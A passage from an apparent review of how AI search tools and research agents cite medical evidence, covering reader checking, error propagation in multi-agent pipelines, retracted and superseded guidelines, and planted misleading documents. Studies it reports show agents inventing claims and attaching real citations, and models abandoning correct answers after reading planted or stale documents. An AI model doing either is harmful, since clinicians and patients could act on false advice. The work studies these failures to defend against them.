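A total score can hide a serious weakness. Hunyuan's references scored fairly well on authority (3.02) but poorly on currency (1.76). Mistral's scored high on relevance (3.48) but lowest of all the systems on authority (2.36). These scores are only a rough guide to current medical answers, because the researchers collected the answers in July 2025 and the questions covered subjects such as sports, politics and science.

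Medical studies have found similar weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all the references GPT-4o cited from memory were from before 2018. In the study by Rao and colleagues, 18% of the web addresses GPT-5.1 cited led to Reddit, even though the prompt asked for academic sources. In the SourceCheckup preprint, about 90% of cited addresses were from the United States. An American guideline may fully support a claim but still be a poor basis for treatment in a country with different drugs or recommendations.

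Software can check a publication date or a website's country, but none of these automated evaluations assesses whether a trial's patients resemble the patient in question, which takes clinical judgement.

### Do readers check?

Ouyang and Narechania had 12 students use the nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate, but the students rarely used the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references had scored poorly on accuracy.

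The sample is tiny, but a larger experiment found a similar pattern. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked citations in only 193 cases (9.77%). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. When participants checked citations that the researchers had chosen at random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so irrelevant citations seem to add little credibility once people check them.

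Self-reported habits are more encouraging. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, most of whom said they verify answers at least some of the time. Rao and colleagues cite a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verify citations from AI, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment on 5,151 people, varying the information shown with a chatbot's answer. Showing sources or the chatbot's confidence slightly changed first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever information accompanied them, so misplaced trust may be less of a risk in medicine than in everyday use.

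Clinicians have more knowledge to check an answer with, but not necessarily more time. American and Dutch doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, asked the model further questions, or looked at how reliable its sources were. The references gave them a sense of security, but recognising a source as reputable doesn't show that it supports the claim.

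Checking that a citation supports a claim takes longer than checking that it exists. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one dataset and 15 to 60 in another. In the study by Rao and colleagues, Gemini's research agent averaged 113 web addresses per report, so a reader spending two minutes on each would need nearly four hours to check them all. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking takes this much effort, citations may lead readers to stop looking instead of inspecting the evidence, but they have not tested this.

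Quotes shown beside each claim would make checking faster, and the students' preference for hovering over clicking suggests that people might read them. The quotes may also increase trust. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations much more when the system split them into single claims and linked each claim to a guideline. But if a quote is incomplete, that trust may be misplaced. A busy clinician who sees the right drug, dose and purpose in the aspirin quote could easily miss that it omits when to start.

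## Do research agents that search many times ground their reports better?

A research agent runs many searches, which can find evidence that the first one missed. But the agent also collects more text than one prompt can usefully hold, so the model that writes its report often works from other models' notes instead of the retrieved passages. Each round of note-taking can lose a detail or a citation.

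### How a research agent works

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems: AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these held the top three open-source places on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks from 22 fields. AI-Q, made by Nvidia, divides the work between four kinds of agent, each a language model or search tool with its own job:

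1. A planner writes an outline of the report.
2. Searchers query the web. For each query, they return snippets copied from the top three pages and a short summary of all three.
3. Researchers read the snippets and summaries and write notes of about a page, with citations.
4. An orchestrator hands out research tasks, reads the notes and writes the final report.

MS-Agent adds a reporter that drafts the report one chapter at a time for the orchestrator to edit. In all three systems, models choose the queries and decide when to stop, so research agents perform active retrieval on a large scale.

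### One finding on its way to the report

Hirsch and colleagues traced a claim about the US Space Force through one AI-Q run.

| Stage | Content | Faithful to its input? |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The Space Force has set up an office to coordinate its work between the Earth and the Moon | – |
| Searcher's summary | The office will share tracking data with NASA and allies, and the data will go into joint databases | No |
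| Researcher's note | The office will put tracking data into joint databases (cites two pages) | Yes |
| Final report | The Space Force plans to put tracking data into shared databases (cites three pages) | Yes |

The searcher invented the data-sharing plan, and the researcher attached citations to it. The orchestrator then repeated the note accurately, so the reader sees an unsupported claim with links to three real articles.

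Sometimes the orchestrator keeps the content but the citation is wrong. In another run, a researcher had sources for the share of pension assets invested in infrastructure but cited only an OECD report that didn't support the figures, and the orchestrator copied the figures and the citation. In a third run, a researcher invented a set of software commands and cited the real manual. The orchestrator replaced the commands with a vague statement about what the software can do, which made the invention harder to spot.

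### Testing each agent against its own input

Comparing a finished report with its sources can show that a sentence is unsupported, but not which agent caused the problem. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compared each agent's output with the text that agent had received. An agent that accurately repeats an earlier mistake passes this test.

A judge model, GPT-5-mini, first looks for text in the agent's input that supports the whole sentence. It then checks whether that text had citations and whether the sentence kept them. The first failed check determines the type of error.

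Suppose an orchestrator receives three notes about apixaban. The first is the rule that patients who meet two of three criteria take 2.5 mg, with a citation to source 1. The second is a warning against stopping the drug early, with a citation to source 2. The third is an uncited remark that doctors often reduce the dose for patients who meet only one criterion.

| Error type | What the orchestrator writes | Citation |
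|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Patients who meet one criterion should take 2.5 mg | Source 1 |
| Uncited input reliance | Doctors often reduce the dose when only one criterion applies | Source 1 |
| Uncited output | Patients who meet two criteria should take 2.5 mg | None |
| Insufficient citations | Patients who meet two criteria should take 2.5 mg and should not stop early | Source 1 |

Only the first sentence misreports the notes. The last two are correct, but a reader can't fully check them.

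The researchers ran each system on 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task. They sampled snippets whole and checked only whether the source page supported them. The table shows the share of samples with a mistake.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searchers' summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
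| Planner's outline | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Snippets have an advantage here because they are copies, so they can fail in only one way. But lost citations don't explain the gap between AI-Q's snippets and its researchers' notes. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes in the notes, so about 56% of the sampled sentences contained something the researcher's input did not support.

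Summarising several pages together seems harder than summarising one. Each of AI-Q's summaries covers several pages, while those in the other two systems cover a single page. MS-Agent's 0.9% may make it look slightly better than it is, because it passes short pages through without summarising them.

The choice of model probably also matters. AI-Q's orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2, but its researcher agents run on Nemotron Nano 30B, a much smaller model. TrajectoryKit uses another small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every job, and its orchestrator made by far the most mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains these differences better than an agent's place in the chain, but they didn't swap the models to test this.

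### Which mistakes reach the reader

Many notes are left out of the report. To find where the errors in the report came from, the researchers took each sentence that its citations didn't support and worked backwards until they found an agent that had failed its own test.

| Measure | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences needing a citation that had adequate support | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
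| Errors that began at the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

AI-Q's orchestrator caused 84.7% of the final errors, although its researchers made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because the orchestrator left out many of the faulty notes, and partly because the search for a cause stops at the first failed agent it finds. If a researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts.

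Most errors in AI-Q's and MS-Agent's reports were missing or incomplete citations, not unsupported statements. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. If each failed sentence contained one error, about 13% of AI-Q's sentences that needed a citation would be hallucinations (41.3% × 0.31), compared with 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. Some of the hallucinated statements may be true, because the test checks them only against what the agent had read.

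TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality, so this measure doesn't reliably show whether the sources support the text.

On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the judge's label matched the human annotators' final label 76% of the time. The annotators also disagreed with one another before a third person settled the difficult cases (Cohen's kappa was 0.71). The split between types of error could therefore be off by several points. The tasks covered general subjects, so the rates may differ for medical reports.

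### Two small changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce these errors, testing each separately on 50 tasks. In one, they replaced the researchers' notes to the orchestrator with the original snippets from the pages those notes cited. In the other, they added "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's prompt.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
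|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to use cited information only | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five points, but the gains are uncertain because the standard errors were three to four points. Report quality hardly changed without the notes. This may be the more informative result, because it suggests that the orchestrator needed the researchers to find pages but not to rewrite them.

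With an added instruction to cite its input, the orchestrator's share of the final errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, while the researchers' share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The instruction can't correct errors already in the notes the orchestrator receives.

### Half the troponin papers

A report can cite its sources correctly and still miss much of the evidence. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested this in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, using a 2006 review that Niederer co-wrote. The review collected measurements of how strongly calcium binds to cardiac troponin C, a protein that helps control the heartbeat. Its main table drew on 19 papers, some from the 1980s.

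Seven research agents each had five attempts to find up to 20 relevant papers and extract the measurements. The table gives results for the three that extracted the data most accurately.

| Agent | Expert-chosen papers found | Data extracted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.9% | 37.1% |
| Edison's literature agent | 29.5% | 34.6% |

Even the best agent missed almost half the papers, and the share it found ranged from 37% in one run to 74% in another. None of these three invented a reference, but Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of the 60 different papers it cited, and only two of its references were free of errors.

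The models did much better when the researchers gave them the papers and an expert's instructions. GPT-5.5 then extracted 95.7% of the data correctly and Opus 4.7 extracted 90.6%. If an agent found 53.7% of the papers and read them as well as Opus 4.7 did, it would get about 49% of the data right. Missing papers therefore seem to explain most of the drop to 39.9%. Paywalls may explain some of the rest, since 37% of the real papers the agents cited were not freely available.

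This is one old and narrow topic, and newer models have since appeared, but there is a similar pattern in machine learning. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 published surveys on language models. The best agent found only 20.9% of the papers the surveys cited. Three newer agents tested later found at most 25.1%, and the improvement came mainly from listing more papers.

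To measure support and coverage together, Chaganti multiplied the share of cited claims that had support by the share of the right papers that the model cited. With papers found by search, the product was only 0.22, because the small model cited about 40% of the right papers. The longer excerpts improved support but barely changed that 40%.

### Following references from paper to paper

Repeated search can find references that the first searches miss. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. Keyword searches found less than 20% of the references. Following the references in the papers found, and then the references in those papers, raised the share to more than 80%.

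Finding 80% of the references took a list of up to 10,000 candidates, far more than an agent could read closely. The best ranking put 22% of the references in the first 100 results and 52% in the first 1,000. The system also worked from the full text of each finished paper, which someone starting a new review would not have.

Human reference lists are an imperfect standard. A judge model in this study rated only 51% of the authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automated lists of the same length. The authors were also 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a past co-author. But the judge model was given only the titles and abstracts of the cited papers, so it could easily underrate a paper cited for a method or software.

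This matters more for the survey results than for the troponin study, where each missing paper meant missing measurements. Even there, the models' answers helped the researchers find mistakes in the original table, including a wrong conversion factor.

### PaperQA2 and its successors

Research agents look better on tests with a single correct answer. PaperQA2, from FutureHouse, can search for papers, extract evidence and follow citations before it answers. *PaperQA2* (Rodriques, 2024) reports that the agent was more accurate than doctoral and postdoctoral biologists on LitQA2, a set of questions about research papers. *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark* (Rodriques and Skarlinski, 2025) reports that the agent later led that benchmark by more than ten points.

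*Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to PaperQA2 that can also read figures and tables. The model now has more freedom to inspect documents and decide when to answer. Edison Scientific, the company that developed it, reports that these changes raised accuracy by 15% to 45% over PaperQA2, depending on the task. A slower version that uses more computation per question scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro.

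These results come from LABBench2, a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology tasks that Edison also helped to create. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) found that web search and other tools greatly improved general-purpose models' answers about papers, patents and clinical trials. The models read figures and tables well when given them as images, less well when they had to find them in a paper, and worse still when they had to find the paper first. Supplementary files were harder for them to use than the main text.

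The same family of agents ranked only third in the troponin study. Limited access to paywalled papers may be one reason, since 91% of the papers Edison's agent cited there were free to read. White and colleagues built their benchmarks around papers that agents can open, whereas important troponin papers may have been behind paywalls. Answering a question about one paper also differs from finding every paper on a topic.

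Medical reports are even harder. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and research agents by comparing the clinical guidelines they wrote for tumours with the World Health Organization (WHO) classification. The best overall score was 0.631 out of 1. The score also covers qualities such as depth and clinical usefulness, so it doesn't mean that 63% of the statements were correct. One component rewards both the number of references and their relevance, so a system can earn 40% of that component's points by citing enough sources, even if none match the WHO's.

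### More searching, less rewriting

Agents can recover from many failed steps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined complete records of agents' work. On one set of general questions, an agent made a technical error, such as choosing the wrong tool, in 72% of its steps but still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On a harder set, it made errors in only 25% of its steps but answered 17% of the questions correctly.

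Being able to search again doesn't help an agent that stops too early. In one set of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 75. Two other agents each wrote 100 long reports, and a judge model found unsupported content in 25 of the first agent's reports and 80 of the second's. The first agent drifted from the user's request more often, in 51 of its reports.

None of these studies gave the same model the same questions with one search and with many, and then checked the citations. They therefore don't show that research agents ground their reports better than ordinary RAG. They do suggest that the benefit comes from searching and much of the damage from rewriting, which a simple calculation can separate. Let r be the chance that one search finds a needed fact, and k the chance that a rewrite preserves both the fact and its citation. After n independent searches and m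 rewrites,

probability that the fact reaches the report intact = (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) · kᵐ

The next table uses invented values of 0.4 for r and 0.8 for k.

| Searches | Rewrites | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% |
| 5 | 3 | 47% |
| 20 | 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 1 | 74% |

With three rewrites, going from five searches to 20 adds only four points, while cutting the rewrites to one adds 27. Real searches often miss the same papers for the same reasons, so the extra searches would add less than four points. Giving the orchestrator original text lengthens its prompt, which can cause it to overlook evidence. But in AI-Q, replacing the notes with snippets removed one rewrite without a measurable loss of quality.

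## What happens when the retrieved documents are wrong, outdated or planted?

An answer can match its sources and still be false. A widely cited 2020 trial reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, helped clear the coronavirus, but the journal later retracted the paper. If a system retrieves the abstract and the model reports its conclusion accurately, the citation is real and supports the claim, but the reader gets a retracted result.

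### Retracted papers

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles, including the hydroxychloroquine trial. Ten were the most cited retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database, and five were recent retractions. For each article, the researchers requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

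ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. In the overviews and lists, Microsoft Copilot included a retracted article without a warning in 13% of cases and SciSpace in 53%.

These results come from mid-2025. The grading was strict, so a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" got no credit for recognising the retraction. But the figures for overviews may overstate how well some tools did, because a tool that never found the article passed by leaving it out.

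A test by Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, shows how misleading that kind of pass can be. They took conclusions from 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three models which study had reached each one. DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, but it made up references in 82 answers. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in a little over 60% of them. The questions pointed to retracted papers, so ChatGPT-4o was right to find them, but it failed in the remaining answers by not warning that the papers had been retracted.

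### Why similarity can't separate a sound trial from a retracted one

An embedding search compares a passage's text with the question, and a retraction changes neither. The journal publishes a notice and databases record it, but the passage's score stays the same unless someone edits the stored text. Fabricated trials also describe randomisation, doses and outcomes in the same vocabulary as sound ones, so the two have similar embeddings. BM25 and rerankers use the same text and have the same problem.

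Language models can't reliably identify a retracted paper from its title and abstract. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. Each model incorrectly labelled between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. The opposite mistake was rare, with 28 false claims of retraction in a comparison set of 34,070 articles.

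Training on scientific papers doesn't reliably teach a model which ones were retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched a large corpus of scientific papers for work retracted before December 2022. It estimates that the corpus contained 48% of the retracted health and biology papers it looked for. In a sample of retracted papers from the corpus, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus.

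Similarity is also a poor guide to whether other research disputes a finding. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) collected PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025 about medicines regulated in Australia, and used a classifier to estimate how strongly each abstract contradicted the others found for the same question. The retrieval score combined similarity with recency and a penalty for repetition. The paper's counts imply that the share of highly contradictory abstracts barely changed with this score. It was 29% for scores below 0.2, 30% for scores between 0.2 and 0.4, and 26% for scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

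The same study provides weaker evidence that contradictions make answers worse. When five models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of the highest-ranked ones, their answers' word overlap with official medicine leaflets fell by about 12% on average. It also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the loss probably came from using less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is also a poor measure of accuracy.

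### What a retraction filter would catch

Retraction status is easy to look up. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* randomly sampled 400 retracted papers and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open research index, which flagged 392 as retracted. A retrieval system could check each paper against such an index before adding it to the prompt.

Filtering out a retracted paper would not remove the claims that other papers had taken from it. Of the sampled retracted papers, 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those works may have cited the papers to criticise them. An attempt in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* to determine how the works used the retracted papers failed the study's own accuracy check.

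A machine-written paper may attribute a false claim to a study that doesn't exist. A system that retrieves the paper can then repeat the claim and cite a real publication for it. Researchers post preprints before peer review, and reviewers may later correct a dose or a result. Because the preprint and the journal version will still be nearly identical in wording, a search may return the uncorrected preprint.

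To measure reliance on retracted work, *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes the score

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

If one of a report's 40 supporting citations were to a retracted paper, the report would still score 0.975, even if its main recommendation were based only on that paper. *Dead Science Walking* acknowledges that a high average isn't reassuring, because retracted papers are concentrated in contested subjects.

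### Superseded guidelines

Publishers revise clinical guidance far more often than journals retract papers, and the old version was usually sound when it appeared. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Between the two editions, the publisher revised 283 US topics, and 140 of the revisions changed the clinical advice. The researchers, mostly at Google, turned these changes into 630 patient scenarios and tested seven Gemini models on them.

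Without any documents, an average of 70.9% of the models' plans followed the new advice. Web search raised this by 4.6 points, less than a third of the 15.0-point gain from giving the models the revised article. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single search can miss a recent revision or return older sources. When they gave the models the old article, all seven did worse than with no document.

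Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the plans, which could favour some answers over others. On a separate set of 200 plans, though, the automated grader gave the same rating as physicians 89% of the time.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document overturns a model's correct answer. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them medical. One concerns the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. When the prompt included the old recommendation and its year, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Developers often add such instructions to keep a model's answers faithful to its sources.

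GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was no safer. It abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document, which it had apparently been instructed to follow.

The researchers then tested whether models use dates. For 50 of the changes in advice, they showed the models the same old document with two different dates for "today", one before the advice changed and one after. The models' answers changed only slightly. But when the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the prompt gave that date in a sentence and in all 50 when it gave the date in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

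A model can't tell from a publication date alone whether a document still applies. A 2015 guideline may be current if nobody has replaced it, and one from 2024 may already be out of date. If the collection recorded when each recommendation expired and what replaced it, the model would have a rule for deciding which recommendations to use.

Ranking newer documents higher helps less. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, each search returned one current document and two outdated ones. Adding recency to the ranking reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could raise the outdated documents in the ranking.

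### Guidelines that disagree

Two current guidelines can give different advice. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites an analysis of guidance on preventing cardiovascular disease, in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations were consistent.

Some of these differences are between countries. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of scenarios on points where the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice differ. Without documents, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. On international cases, they sometimes used local terms, such as the British emergency number 999, but still applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment.

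Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points. The correct country's edition of the guideline raised it by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and roughly halved the gap with the US score. The wrong country's edition sharply lowered both scores. A system without the patient's location can therefore retrieve a current, authoritative guideline and still give the wrong advice.

Search tools can also favour one country. OpenEvidence, a search tool widely used by clinicians, often assumes that the user practises in the United States, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review by two University of Toronto library staff members, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026). When they asked it about cervical screening, 12 of 13 references were American on one date and 19 of 23 on another. In UpToDate, an established reference site, 50 of 74 were American.

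Knowing the patient's country isn't enough when experts disagree about the evidence itself. For chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), the UK's guideline body, NICE, advises against cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment. Its German counterpart, IQWiG, interprets the same trial differently and reports a short-term benefit. A system that retrieves only one of these positions will present a disputed view as settled, and one that blends them may produce advice that neither body gives.

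*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that shows disagreements between guidelines, using a handmade register of four conflicts and each guideline's position on them. If a question involves one of these conflicts and the retrieved passages disagree, the software instructs the model to report both positions and name their sources. On questions about conflicts, a small judge model gave the system 92.5 out of 100. The same language model scored 87.6 without retrieval and 86.2 with a simpler version of retrieval, so ordinary retrieval did not help with these questions.

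The advantage is uncertain. Three medical graduate students also rated the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and across all question types they scored the full system at 93.6 and the language model alone at 94.1. Those ratings don't show results separately for the conflict questions, where the register should matter most. A register also covers only the disagreements that someone has entered, and entering four for a single disease took manual work.

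### Health misinformation and planted documents

A web search can return pages that were wrong from the start. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested how such pages affect a model's answers to 49 health questions from a research competition on misinformation. They used real web pages that experts had already labelled as helpful or harmful, along with documents written or altered to mislead. They gave the model one document at a time and checked whether its answer agreed with the medical evidence.

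| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Most damaging type of planted document | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

On general health questions, one harmful page cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by more than half, and with the worst planted documents it answered almost no questions correctly. GPT-5 was no more resistant to those worst documents. Both models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better, which the researchers attribute to safety training focused on the subject.

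Accuracy also depended on how the user worded the question. With a harmful page in the prompt, GPT-4.1 was right 50.9% of the time when the question leaned towards the correct answer and 32.6% when it leaned towards the wrong one. Users whose questions reflect a false belief are therefore less likely to be corrected.

These figures measure what happens after a bad document reaches the model, not how often one does. The questions also overlap with those in *HealthContradict*, because Zhang and colleagues drew on the same competition, so the two studies are not fully independent. The worst case is a prompt whose only document is a bad one. Amirshahi and colleagues found that models could stay accurate when the prompt also contained helpful evidence, which is a reason to retrieve from several independent sources even when the top result seems to settle the question.

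### Restricting the search to approved sites

One defence is to keep unreliable sites out of the search. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested this with 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. Three models from the search company Perplexity answered each question four times using the open web and four times using only the academy's website and its journals' site. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which setting had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

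| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence, which searches medical literature, got 82.5% right. The restriction helped the weakest model most and cut its share of plainly wrong answers by about a third. That share hardly changed in the two stronger models, so their gains came mainly from partly correct answers becoming correct.

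The study did not measure how much coverage the system lost when it was restricted to approved sites. Every question came from the academy's own guidelines, so those sites should always have contained the answer. A clinician may ask about a drug interaction or a rare disease that the guidelines don't cover, and the restricted system would then find little relevant material.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that restricting a model to approved sites halves its accuracy on questions those sites don't cover, and that its open-web accuracy is the same on all questions. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro would then gain 7.8 points on covered questions and lose 40.6 on the others, so the restriction would lower its overall accuracy once uncovered questions exceeded 16% of the total (7.8 / 48.4). For Sonar, which would gain more and lose less, the threshold is 37%.

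Approving a whole site can also let in unreliable documents, because a journal's website can carry retracted papers and a medical society's website can keep old guidelines online. Masanneck and colleagues suggest having a separate model choose the approved sites for each question, which would widen coverage but add another step that can fail.

### Ranking by strength of evidence

Some sound, current papers deserve more weight than others. A large randomised trial is usually better evidence of a drug's effect than a report on a few patients, but a similarity search may rank the report higher because it resembles the question more closely. *Med-R²* (2025) therefore assigns each retrieved document one of nine levels of evidence and uses that level when reranking the results.

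Other systems borrow more from the methods of systematic reviews. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes one, Quicker, that applies GRADE, a framework the World Health Organization uses to rate how certain evidence is. GRADE normally starts randomised trials with a high rating and observational studies with a low one, then lowers the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few patients. Another system, *META-RAG* (2025), ranks evidence by its reliability, how much studies differ and how well their results apply to the case.

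In tests of *META-RAG*, some models that chose their own evidence picked passages closer to the correct answer without becoming more accurate. The researchers think this was because the passages were controversial, which also brought them closer to the wrong answers.

In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which adapts GRADE to rate the literature behind an answer as the clinician reads it. The company says the tool can grade evidence on questions that no formal review has covered (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). Pennic reports no accuracy figures from the announcement to support this claim. One way to test it would be to compare the tool's grades with those expert reviewers had given the same evidence.

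Grading studies by their design would not replace checking for retractions, because a paper on a fabricated trial can describe careful randomisation and thousands of patients, and would then rank above an honest but smaller study.

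## How do the retrieval tools that clinicians use perform?

More than 700,000 American clinicians a month now use OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and answers questions with references. It is free to verified US clinicians and carries advertising. UpToDate subscribers can use a similar service, UpToDate Expert AI. Neither company has published how its tool works, so outsiders can judge the tools only by their answers. The main comparisons with general-purpose models reach opposite conclusions.

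### What clinicians ask

Patel, Finlayson and colleagues (*JAMA*, October 2026) studied about 271 million questions that 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265 over that period. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool most, 2.54 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict.

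A language model sorted the questions by purpose and topic. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that about 52% were about clinical decisions. Physicians asked about treatment and management in 33.1% of their questions and about diagnosis in 13.9%. Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?* (2026) points out that most published evaluations cover diagnosis and exam-style questions, so the tools' reliability on treatments and doses remains largely unknown.

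Nonalgorithmic reports that 35% to 88% of the questions, depending on specialty, were about a field other than the clinician's own. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors see every kind of problem. Clinicians need help most outside their own field, but they are less likely to notice a mistake there. A dermatologist, for example, might miss a wrong apixaban dose that a cardiologist would probably spot.

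The study didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether they changed anyone's care. It had federal funding, but three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. The publisher also has a commercial deal with the company that lets OpenEvidence use the full text of 13 JAMA Network journals, as described in Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. These interests matter less for a count of questions than they would for a judgement of the answers' quality.

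### General-purpose models in the lead

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 public test items, and the general-purpose models did better. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer models and a test on real clinical questions.

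The revised study has three parts. The first uses 500 licensing-exam questions from MedQA. The second uses 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against physician-written criteria. The third uses 100 questions that clinicians had put to a private GPT service at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system produced them. Three physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

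The table combines scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and the study's published *Peer Review File*. The researchers included AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, only in the third part.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
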